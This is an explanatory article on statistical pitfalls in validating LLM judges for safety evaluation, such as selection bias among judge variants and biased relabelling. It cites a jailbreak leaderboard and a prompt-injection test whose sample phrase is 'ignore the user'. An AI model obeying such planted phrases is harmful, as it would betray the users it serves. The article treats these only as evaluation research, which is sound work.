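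*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how similar the errors of 66 image classifiers were on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That implies a correlation between their errors of about 0.6, which would reduce the excess by more than a third. Variants of an LLM judge that share a model and a prompt, and differ only in the threshold, are probably more alike than these classifiers.

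One way to express this similarity is the effective number of candidates, meaning the number of independent, equally good variants that would produce the same excess. When errors are correlated at 0.7, the effective number is about three for eleven judges and about eight for 120 variants.

Real differences in quality also shrink the excess. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which deals with AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the best ones, gives a formula for this. Let s be the standard error and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true agreement. The observed figures then have a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²), and a share of

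h² = τ² / (s² + τ²)

of their variance comes from real differences. On average, this is also the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that is real. The rest is luck. If true agreement varies between variants as much as sampling error does, h² is one half, so half of the winner's lead will disappear on fresh data. If it varies three times as much, h² is 0.9 and only a tenth will disappear.

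In some comparisons the excess is too small to matter. In *GuidedBench*, where DeepSeek-V3 had a large lead, the expected excess is well under a tenth of a point. Large samples also reduce the excess. Mania and colleagues calculate that, on a test set of 50,000 images, researchers could evaluate about 257,000 classifiers and still have a 95% chance that every accuracy figure was within one point of its true value. This assumes that the researchers fixed all the classifiers before seeing any results, but not that the classifiers are similar. The excess is a much bigger problem for a developer with 300 labels and 50 nearly equal variants.

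### A measurement of the excess in prompt selection

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures the excess. The researchers had two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, classify film reviews by sentiment, sentences as subjective or not, and news stories by topic, and recorded which items each candidate prompt got right. They then repeatedly drew a set of prompts and a set of items, picked the prompt with the highest accuracy on those items, and compared that figure with the prompt's accuracy on fresh data. They varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of items from 20 to 200.

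The excess grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, as the formula predicts. It reached 8.8 percentage points (0.088) on the task about subjective sentences, with 100 prompts and 100 items. An excess that large would make a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% appear to score almost 89%.

Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones under both methods of estimating the effective number of candidates. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied, with an effective number between 2% and 4% of the actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for paraphrases and prompts written by people. A developer who asks a language model for fifty versions of a judge's prompt may therefore get much less variety than fifty independent prompts would provide.

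The preprint's effective numbers imply that correlation between candidates makes the bias smaller than in the textbook case of independent candidates, because three independent candidates produce less excess than a hundred. The preprint itself describes correlation as making the bias worse. Accuracy on 100 items has a standard error of at most 0.05, so a hundred independent and equally good prompts could produce an excess of up to 0.125, which is more than the highest excess in the preprint. The preprint also found that a correction treating all the prompts as independent overshot badly.

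The estimates of 1.5 to 3.5 shouldn't be taken too literally, though. Under the simple formula, 3.5 independent candidates would give an excess of at most about 0.05, and an excess of 0.088 would require about 16 candidates. The two methods may estimate a slightly different quantity from the number in that formula, or the pool with the largest excess may have been unusually varied.

The study also differs from safety evaluation. It measures accuracy on tasks with accepted right answers, using small models, whereas a developer validating a safety judge measures agreement with people on questions where people often disagree. The study is good evidence that the excess exists and follows the expected pattern, but it doesn't justify subtracting 8.8 points from a judge's reported agreement.

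### An inflated figure and a wrong choice are different harms

A developer who chooses a variant by observed agreement may pick the best one but report too high an agreement figure for it, or may pick one that is worse than a variant they rejected.

Smith and Winkler examined both in a simple case with three alternatives whose true values were equally spaced. A simulation error made their original disappointment figures too low, which they corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The table gives some of the corrected results in terms of judges. The last column is an additional calculation based on the same assumptions. Everything except the probability is in standard errors.

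| True gap between neighbouring judges | Average excess in the winner's figure | Chance that the winner is the best judge | Average true agreement lost by not having the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

The winner's measured agreement is most inflated when the three judges are equally good, but then it doesn't matter which one the developer picks. The expected loss from choosing the wrong judge is largest when the gaps between judges are moderate, because the choice matters but chance can still reverse their order. With 300 labels and agreement of about 80%, one standard error is 2.3 percentage points. If the gaps are also 2.3 points, the developer on average reports a figure 1.2 points too high and loses 0.7 points of true agreement by sometimes choosing the wrong judge.

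In real comparisons, picking the top scorer can find a nearly optimal variant and still greatly overestimate how good it is. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) selected the best of eight model configurations by their accuracy on 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The winner's reported accuracy was 3.09 points too high on average, but its true accuracy was only 0.44 points below the best configuration's. The excess could have reached 8.9 points if all eight configurations had been equally good and their errors independent, so similar errors and real differences in quality must have removed much of it.

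The reported winner is often not the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* studied rankings of language models, using data calibrated to a public leaderboard, and found that the top-ranked model was truly the best in 0% to 58% of resampled tests. This can happen because several models are almost tied, in which case users lose little by choosing the wrong one. A near tie can still matter for safety judges, because judges with the same agreement can report very different shares of harmful transcripts.

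Cawley and Talbot found a case where a wider search led to a clearly worse choice. They compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version had one setting that controlled how it measured the similarity between examples, and the flexible version had a separate setting for each feature. With perfect tuning, the flexible version could never be worse, because it can copy the simple one by making all its settings equal. On a heart disease dataset, the tuned flexible version looked better on the score used for tuning, but it misclassified 22.8% of new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. The tuning had 13 feature settings to adjust and only 170 training examples, so it fitted chance patterns in the sample.

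Cawley and Talbot also measured how much selection makes a reported result look better than it is. A common procedure was to choose a model's settings using all the data, then repeatedly split the data into training and test portions. They compared it with a stricter procedure that chose the settings again within each split, without access to the test portion. The common procedure made the error rate look lower on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. Most of these differences are small, but they tuned only two settings, and several differences were as large as the typical difference between competing methods.

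The two harms also call for different remedies. Fresh labels can give an accurate figure for the chosen judge, but the judge may still be a poor choice. To choose a better one, the developer needs more labels, or fewer and better candidates, before choosing. Statisticians have developed ways to correct an inflated figure, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*.

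### Honest developers and uncounted variants

Keeping the variant that agrees best with people is a sensible rule, but even a developer who reports exactly what they measured will report a figure that is too high on average, because the same luck that raised the figure also helped the variant win. Careful labelling helps only if it reduces the random error in the figures. The same thing happens in randomised experiments. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that people who adopt the best-performing treatment tend to favour treatments whose results were high partly through noise.

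Successive drafts of one prompt count as variants too. Suppose a developer makes ten edits to a prompt and keeps each one only if agreement on the 300 labels rises. If none of the edits makes a real difference, the final prompt's agreement is overstated, on average, by as much as the winner's in a formal comparison of eleven equally good prompts.

Keeping every edit that appears to help can even make a judge worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* works out the case of a harmful change whose standard error is as large as the harm. If an edit lowers true agreement by one point, for example, and the standard error is also one point, the edit will still appear to help about 16% of the time. When it does, the developer sees an average gain of about half a point, which is about 1.5 points too high.

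A long series of edits can therefore continue past the point where more edits help. Cawley and Talbot simulated this by tuning a classifier step by step on 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each. The score used for tuning kept improving, but the error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as further changes fitted the quirks of the 64 examples.

Software that edits prompts automatically makes it easy to lose count of how many variants have been tried. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates an LLM judge as new human feedback arrives. In one of its methods, a language model writes twelve new rubrics. The system scores these and the current rubric on the same batch of labelled examples, then keeps the best of the thirteen. After six such updates, the log would show at most seven versions of the judge, although the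 system would have tried 72 new rubrics. Anyone who reported the winning score from one of those batches would be reporting the highest of thirteen scores. Kleinkop and colleagues avoid this by testing each judge on a stream of conversations in which updates can't use later conversations.

People who read individual disagreements can fit the labels more closely than a blind search would. If the judge wrongly flagged a transcript about fireworks, the developer may add a sentence saying that fireworks are harmless. That sentence fixes the error on that transcript but may rarely apply to others. In theory, revising variants in this way can be far worse than choosing among variants fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues note that, with k variants and n labels, the error with fixed variants is on the order of √(log k / n), while an adaptive search can produce a bias as large as √(k / n). Going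 from 10 variants to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.7 and the second by 10.

In practice the damage is often much smaller. Mania and colleagues cite researchers who built new test sets for ImageNet and another popular image collection, and found little or no overfitting after almost a decade of reuse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* also examined a live run of an automatic search that generates new prompts from successful earlier ones. The excess on all three tasks was within the range that the paper's simple resampling predicted, so basing new prompts on earlier results added little. Neither result should much reassure a developer who rewrites a prompt after studying its mistakes on 300 transcripts, because the ImageNet test set had 50,000 images, and a search guided by overall scores uses less information about individual labels than a person who reads them.

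Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, provide a recent example of what hand-tuning may do to a judge. Their judge rated, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a generated text followed its input data. They labelled 540 texts themselves, then repeatedly revised the prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview to bring its scores closer to their labels. They tested the final prompt on the same 540 texts and on another 108 that they had labelled but not used for tuning. They also tested it with Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured agreement using weighted kappa.

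| Judge | 540 texts used for tuning | 108 other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek's kappa fell by about 0.2, while the other four judges' kappas stayed about the same or rose. Harder texts alone can't explain the drop, because all five judges scored the same 108 texts. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which fits the fact that they had tuned the prompt only on DeepSeek's mistakes. The evidence isn't conclusive, since 108 texts leave a wide margin of error. The share of texts on which DeepSeek gave exactly the human score fell from 54.8% to 48.1%, which could easily be chance.

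They chose Kimi K3 as their main judge, partly because Claude Opus 5 was too expensive to run on the full dataset. They were testing whether language models are less faithful to facts they have reason to think are false, and the choice of judge changed the result. The measured difference was 0.177 points on the five-point scale with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi.

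## How else can the labels or the agreement statistic flatter a metric?

A developer who builds only one judge avoids the winner's curse but can still report an agreement figure that is too high. The developer might choose the statistic after seeing the results, recheck only the labels that count against the judge, make labellers give one answer when two are reasonable, or leave out the hardest transcripts. Most of this error is systematic, so labelling more transcripts the same way won't remove it.

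### Choosing the statistic after seeing the results

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, tested whether language models can distinguish a real instruction from text that only quotes one, such as a web page containing the words "ignore the user". Three small models each responded to 18 prompts, for a total of 54 responses. An LLM judge, GLM-4.7-Flash, labelled each response in six ways, and Reynolds compared these labels with human labels by Reynolds. In the table, "constant answer" is the agreement a judge would get by always giving the most common label. The last column covers only the responses with a less common label.

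| What the judge labelled | Agreement | Constant answer | Kappa | Less common labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 |
| Type of risk | 83.3% | 81.5% | 0.27 | 1 of 10 |
| Cause of failure | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.40 | 6 of 18 |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 |
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |

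Someone who wanted to promote this judge could truthfully say that it agreed with an expert 98% of the time. That figure is for refusals, and only two of the 54 responses were refusals. On safety risk, the judge did worse than one that always answered "no risk", and it matched none of the 11 labels that recorded a risk. (It did notice some of them. A kappa of 0.14 is only possible if it gave at least four of the 11 a label other than "no risk", though not the label Reynolds had given.)

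Reynolds reports all six results and presents them as a warning about LLM judges. The sample is too small to conclude much about this judge. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the 54 responses provide little more information than 18 independent ones. The 95% interval for the safety-risk kappa runs from −0.09 to 0.33.

The choice of statistic can also change which judge looks best. Reynolds had two more models judge the same responses. Mistral Small agreed with Reynolds on task success 77.8% of the time, the highest of the three, but it never used the label "partial", so it missed all 11 partial successes. Mistral 7B agreed only 64.8% of the time, less than if it had always given the most common label, but it found two of the 11.

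A much larger comparison shows the same effect. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had chosen the better answer or declared a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth by percent agreement but thirteenth by kappa.

A developer can avoid this by naming one statistic before running the judge and reporting the score of a constant answer next to it. The developer should also report agreement on harmful and harmless transcripts separately, because harmless ones usually dominate the total. Beating a constant answer is easy, however. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that scorers blind to the quality being judged could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

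### Rechecking only the disagreements

If the developer rechecks only the transcripts where the judge and the human label differ, agreement can rise but can't fall. This recheck can seem sensible because people make mistakes when they label transcripts.

For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measures how easily jailbreaks make models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. GPT-5.4-mini scores each response on how fully it complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response counts as a successful jailbreak only if it passes the thresholds for all three.

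To validate this evaluator, five members of FAR.AI's red team, whose job is to attack models, labelled 600 responses. The evaluator disagreed with 84 of the labels. It flagged 10 responses that the red team had marked as failed jailbreaks and missed 74 that they had marked as successful. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 without seeing the evaluator's verdict, the first label or the direction of the disagreement. They changed 18 labels, 16 from "jailbroken" to "not jailbroken" and two the other way.

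| | First labels | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 516 of 600 (86.0%) | 534 of 600 (89.0%) |
| Failed jailbreaks wrongly flagged | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |
| Successful jailbreaks missed | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |

The main text gives the figures in the last column, and the appendix gives the error rates before the second pass. With only two possible labels, every change to a disputed label turns a disagreement into an agreement. Relabelling could turn an agreement into a disagreement only among the other 516 responses, where the evaluator and the first label might both have been wrong, but nobody relabelled those in the review.

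Relabelling only the transcripts where the judge and the human label disagree raises agreement even for a useless judge. Suppose a judge tosses a coin for each of 1,000 transcripts, and two people labelling the same transcript differ 10% of the time. The coin matches about 500 of the first labels. If someone relabels the other 500, about 50 labels will change to match the coin, and agreement will rise from 50% to 55%. Relabelling the 500 agreements as well would turn about 50 of them into disagreements and bring the figure back to 50%.

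By the same reasoning, if the second-pass reviewers were exactly as reliable as the first labellers, relabelling all 600 responses would on average have left agreement at 86.0%. If they were more careful, some of the three-point gain to 89.0% is real, because the first labellers' mistakes had counted against the evaluator. The true figure could also be below 86.0% if the evaluator and the labellers tended to make the same mistakes, such as accepting confident but useless instructions.

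The review had a larger effect on the results for GPT-5.5. People had first marked five of its 100 responses as successful jailbreaks, and the evaluator had missed all five. After the review, none of the five counted as a jailbreak, so the evaluator had no successes to miss. Nobody reviewed the 93 responses that people had marked as failures and the evaluator hadn't flagged.

Blinding reviewers to the evaluator's verdict prevents them from siding with it, but doesn't affect which responses they review. Reviewers who know that a batch contains only disputed cases may also label it differently from an ordinary batch.

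Mixing in a random sample of the agreements would solve both problems. Suppose the reviewers had also relabelled 100 of the 516 agreements and changed three. That would imply about 15 changes among all 516, and the corrected agreement would be

(516 − 15 + 18) / 600 = 86.5%

If only 3.5% of the agreements changed, the whole gain would be cancelled. A sample of 100 would give a rough estimate, since three changes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 8.5%. The corrected agreement could then be from about 82% to 88%.

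Timm and colleagues already had some of the data they needed. A second annotator had independently labelled 120 responses, 20% of the sample, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.80. If those 120 were chosen at random, the evaluator agreed with the first label on about 103 of them. The researchers used the second labels only to measure how consistent the annotators were.

The leaderboard's main comparison holds despite these problems. In a random search, the researchers found 63 jailbreaks that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in some category against Grok 4.5, and none against GPT-5.6 Sol. A three-point error in the evaluator's agreement couldn't explain that difference.

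Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with a procedure they call discrepant or discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect standard test, then use a third test only on patients for whom the first two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against the procedure because it gives biased estimates.

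Some medical studies retest conflicting results but don't let the retests change the main result. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes 86 conflicting results. A third test agreed with the new test in 55 of them, but the researchers didn't reclassify any. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also bases its performance figures on the original comparison and reports the follow-up separately. However, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* still reports that agreement on positive results "improved" to 95.3% after extra tests on the conflicting results alone.

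AI developers would lose nothing by taking the more cautious approach of reporting agreement with the original labels as the main figure and agreement with the adjudicated labels as additional information.

### Forcing one answer when several are reasonable

A second look can correct a careless label, but some transcripts don't have a single right label. An answer that explains how to pick locks may be harmful if "harmful" includes anything that could help a burglar, but harmless if the word covers only instructions that are hard to find elsewhere. If the rubric doesn't specify which meaning to use, a careful rater may find both labels reasonable.

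Most validation studies make raters choose a single label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that raters should instead mark every label they consider reasonable. The paper calls the labels a rater marks a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are "yes", "no" and "both".

Suppose 30% of raters think only "harmful" is a reasonable label for the answer about locks, 40% think only "harmless" is, and 30% would accept either. If they have to choose one label, and those who would accept either split evenly, 45% will choose "harmful" and 55% "harmless". The majority label is "harmless", although 60% of the raters would have accepted "harmful".

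In a second group with no undecided raters, 45% might accept only "harmful" and 55% only "harmless". This group would give the same forced answers as the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers don't in general determine the response sets behind them unless the task gives raters a separate option for every possible set, so collecting more forced answers doesn't help.

When raters must pick one label, people and models may handle unclear cases differently, which affects the validation of a judge. One judge might accept the same labels as people but choose "harmful" whenever both "harmful" and "harmless" are reasonable, while people usually choose "harmless". Another might match people's forced choices but accept "harmful" as reasonable far less often. The second judge would score higher on percent agreement and kappa, even if the developer wants to count every answer that most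 people could reasonably call harmful.

The proposed alternative compares how often people and the judge include each label in their response sets. Write p for the share of people who accept a label and q for the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it. The distance for one transcript is

(q − p)² for "harmful" + (q − p)² for "harmless"

and the average over all transcripts measures how far the judge is from people. In the first group, p is 0.6 for "harmful" and 0.7 for "harmless". A judge that accepts "harmful" in eight of ten runs and "harmless" in five has a distance of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

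Guerdan and colleagues tried this on 11 rating tasks, such as judging toxicity or factual consistency, with nine commercial language models as judges. They used each validation method to choose a judge, then measured how well that judge filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen with standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets.

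The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on an assumption about which other labels people would have accepted. The researchers had only forced answers from people, so they simulated this by varying the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of values from the judges, whose response sets they could collect. The experiments show that the standard method can choose a poor judge, but not how often it does so with real raters.

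The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. If that isn't possible, the developer can collect response sets, though these take raters more effort. For existing data with forced answers, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both forced answers and response sets for a small sample and using it to estimate how raters make their choices. In their simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as response sets for the whole dataset.

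### Leaving out the unclear transcripts

Dropping the transcripts that raters labelled "maybe" can inflate the agreement figure. Suppose 60 of the 300 labelled transcripts are unclear in this way, and the judge matches 95% of the labels on the clear ones and 60% on the unclear ones. It matches 228 + 36 = 264 labels overall, or 88%, but the figure rises to 95% if the unclear transcripts are dropped. The 88% is a better guide to how the judge will do on the other 7,700 transcripts, because about a fifth of those will be unclear too.

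Norman and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. On MT-Bench, percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but its percent agreement excludes all pairs that people called ties, while its kappa appears to include them.

The arithmetic suggests that the missing ties account for about half of the gap. The paper describes the three labels (first answer better, second answer better and tie) as balanced. If people use each a third of the time, chance agreement is one third whatever the judge does. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, had an agreement of 84.9% without ties. If it had agreed that often on all pairs, its kappa would have been

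(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The paper reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.511, which implies raw agreement of about 67% on all pairs. Leaving out the ties therefore raised raw agreement by about 17 points, and the correction for chance explains the difference of about 16 points between 67% and 0.511.

Reynolds handled an unclear case more carefully. One prompt gave two conflicting colour instructions and then told the model to follow "the previous instruction". The expected response was to point out the ambiguity, but two models answered "blue" and one answered "green". Reynolds came to doubt the expected response but didn't change it after seeing the results. Reynolds left that decision to later reviewers who wouldn't see the models' answers. The paper reports the models' success rate on pairs of related prompts as 12 of 24 with the disputed pair and 12 of 21 without it.

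Developers can do the same with unclear transcripts. They can decide how to handle them before running the judge, and report how many there were and the agreement with and without them.

### Labels from the people who wrote the rubric

People who write a rubric know what they meant by it, including things they didn't write down. If they also label the transcripts and write the judge's prompt, the judge may match their labels because its prompt reflects their interpretation, which other experts might reject.

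Reynolds's pilot is an extreme case. Reynolds wrote the prompts, the expected responses and all the labels, and the judge saw the expected response each time. The judge's agreement with the labels therefore partly measures how well it could use expected responses written by the labeller. The judge also judged 18 of its own responses.

Reynolds tested how much the answer key helped by running the three judges again without it. Mistral Small's agreement on policy compliance fell from 92.6% to 75.9%, and it recognised three of the seven violations instead of six. This drop was the largest of three noisy changes, so it probably overstates the effect. A statistical model that combined the three judges reduced the estimated drop from 16.7 points to 9.7, with an interval of −1.8 to 25.7. The answer key probably helped, but 18 prompts are too few to tell how much.

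Labellers who work together may agree with each other more than outsiders would agree with them. FAR.AI's five labellers first labelled ten examples, discussed their differences and refined the instructions. Their kappa of 0.80 shows that they applied the instructions in much the same way, but not that an outside chemist or security specialist would agree with them. None of the five labelled as a subject-matter expert. The researchers who built Bloom also labelled their own 40 transcripts.

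Outsiders who have only the written rubric should label at least part of the sample. If they agree with the judge about as often as its developers do, the developers' shared assumptions probably aren't inflating the agreement rate. If they agree much less often, the developers need to find out whether the rubric is unclear or the outsiders understand harm differently.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

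Developers sometimes report that a judge gives the same verdict every time, which can look like evidence of accuracy. Norman and colleagues measured consistency by running judges three to five times on the same pairs of answers. They also swapped the order of the two answers to measure position bias, which is how far the win rate of the answer shown first departs from 50%.

| Judge | Consistency between runs (1 = identical) | Position bias | Kappa on JudgeBench |
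|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.015 | 0.782 |

(Consistency and position bias are from MT-Bench. JudgeBench is a harder set of 350 items with objectively correct answers.)

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. A judge that always preferred the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Safety judges that score one transcript at a time can't have this bias, but they can have others that cause the same mistakes on every run, such as flagging every mention of a weapon.

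A judge's consistency across questions can also be misleading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) discusses Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a judge's scores on several questions rise and fall together. Clustered errors can raise alpha, so a judge with a higher alpha may be less accurate.

Norman and colleagues propose five minimum checks before anyone uses an LLM judge:

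1. Report kappa or a similar statistic next to percent agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times, with randomness set to its minimum and stored answers switched off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If consistency is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

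The fourth check matters because a judge's rank can change greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The cut-offs in the fifth check are less well founded. For example, a judge with a position bias of 0.09 would pass, even though one position wins 59% of the time.

These checks would expose a judge that is consistent but biased, or one whose high agreement is mostly due to chance. They don't cover where the labels came from, whether anyone changed them after seeing the judge's verdicts, or how many other judges the developer tried.

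## Which statistical checks give an agreement figure that survives selection?

The simplest way to remove selection bias is to measure the winning variant on human labels that had no influence on the choice. The developer splits the labelled transcripts into a selection set and a confirmation set. They can compare variants on the selection set as often as they like, but they don't look at the confirmation set until they have chosen a final variant. They then run that variant on the confirmation set once and report the result.

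Testing the winning variant on a confirmation set of new transcripts works because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. The error in its measured agreement there averages zero, as it would for a judge built and checked only once. This holds whether the developer tried five variants or 5,000, and even if they read every mistake on the selection set.

### How many confirmation labels does a developer need?

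The size of the confirmation set depends on how precise the agreement figure needs to be, not on how many variants the developer tried. The table assumes a true agreement of 85% and the price given earlier, about $42 a label.

| Confirmation labels | 95% margin of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points | $4,200 |
| 200 | ±4.9 points | $8,300 |
| 300 | ±4.0 points | $12,500 |
| 544 | ±3.0 points | $22,700 |

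A developer who has 300 labels and can't pay for more could use 150 to select a judge and 150 to confirm its agreement, which gives the confirmed figure a margin of error of 5.7 points. Using fewer labels for selection makes it easier to choose the wrong judge. In the earlier example of three judges whose true agreement was 2.3 points apart, selection lost an average of 0.7 points of true agreement with 300 labels, and would lose about 1.1 with 150. The developer therefore gives up about 0.4 points of true agreement, on average, to get a figure without selection bias.

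The confirmation set works only once. If the developer sees a disappointing 81%, rewrites the prompt and tests it on the same labels, those labels have helped to choose the prompt and the new figure may be too high. The same happens if the developer runs three finalists on 100 confirmation labels and reports the best score, which could be about three points too high on average when agreement is around 85%.

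The confirmation figure will usually be lower than the selection figure, even if nothing went wrong. Suppose a judge scores 90% on 200 selection labels and 85% on 100 confirmation labels. The difference is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to good luck in the selection set, bad luck in the confirmation set, or both. The developer should report 85% with its margin of error. Averaging the two figures would narrow the margin but bring back part of the selection bias.

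### Keeping related transcripts together

A random split can put near-duplicates in both sets. Suppose the developer made the 300 labelled transcripts from 30 test scenarios, ten from each. If one scenario involves fireworks, a random split will almost certainly put some of its transcripts in each set. A rule written for fireworks will then raise agreement in both, so the confirmation figure will be too high as well.

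The remedy is to assign whole scenarios to one set or the other. If the judge will score chatbots that don't exist yet, the developer should also keep all transcripts from some chatbots out of the selection set. For example, a judge may have adapted to one chatbot's way of refusing, and the developer could detect this only with transcripts from a different chatbot.

Related transcripts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. With m transcripts per scenario, and a correlation of c between the judge's errors within a scenario, n labels are worth about

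n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. If c is 0.1 and m is 10, then 100 labels are worth about 53, and the margin of error grows from 7 points to nearly 10. Using more scenarios with fewer transcripts each gives a more precise figure for the same money.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, showed how much the choice of systems matters. The metrics they studied score machine-written summaries automatically, and most are much older than LLM judges. They split the summarising systems and the source documents into halves, used one half to calculate a 95% interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings, and checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three datasets.

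For correlations between whole systems, bootstrap intervals from one half of the data that resampled only documents contained the other half's figure 58% to 70% of the time. Intervals that resampled both documents and systems contained it 82% to 98% of the time. Deutsch and colleagues treat 95% as the target, which is too strict because the other half's figure also has sampling error. If both halves were equally informative, even a perfect 95% interval would contain that figure only about 83% of the time. The intervals that resampled only documents fell short of 83% too.

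Resampling both the systems and the articles made the intervals very wide. On a dataset with 16 systems and 100 news articles, the interval for ROUGE-2's Kendall correlation with human judgement ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 is the version of ROUGE that counts shared word pairs, and Kendall correlation depends on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. By the paper's calculation, ROUGE-2 could have been ordering pairs of systems incorrectly anywhere from 9% to 54% of the time, and researchers had already relied on ROUGE for years. Validating a modern judge on transcripts from a dozen chatbots leaves the same uncertainty about whether it will rank new chatbots correctly.

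### Nested cross-validation and repeated splits

Setting aside half of a small set of labels seems wasteful. Nested cross-validation lets every label contribute to both choosing and measuring, but never to both in the same round. With 50 variants and 300 labelled transcripts, it works as follows:

1. Divide the transcripts into five groups of 60, with related transcripts in the same group.
2. Set one group aside and find the variant with the highest agreement on the other 240 transcripts.
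3. Measure that variant's agreement on the 60 transcripts set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four groups and average the five figures.

The procedure is called "nested" because step 2 can contain its own cross-validation. For example, if each variant has a threshold to adjust, the developer can split the 240 transcripts again to find the best threshold without using the 60. Cawley and Talbot compared common practice with a stricter procedure that worked on the same principle.

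The five rounds may choose different variants. If judge A wins three rounds and judge B wins two, the average estimates the agreement the developer can expect from the rule "take the best of these 50 on 240 labels", not the agreement of either judge. The developer would normally choose the final judge by applying the same rule to all 300 labels. The average tends to slightly underestimate that judge's agreement, because choosing with 300 labels usually works a little better than choosing with 240.

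Nested cross-validation requires every decision to be repeated in every round, which is a serious limitation for LLM judges. Software can repeat a comparison of 50 fixed variants, but a developer who read all 300 transcripts while writing the prompt can't rewrite it as if 60 of them were unseen. The procedure then corrects for the final comparison but not for the earlier hand-tuning.

A margin of error is also hard to calculate. Any two rounds share 180 of their 240 selection labels, so the five figures aren't independent and their spread doesn't reliably measure the uncertainty.

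A related approach is to split the labels in half at random, choose the metric on one half, measure its agreement on the other, and repeat with many different splits. Averaging the results makes the figure less dependent on any one split. But more splits add no new information, so the benefit soon levels off. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, going from one split to five narrowed the confidence interval by 22%, but going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%.

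### How SIREN works

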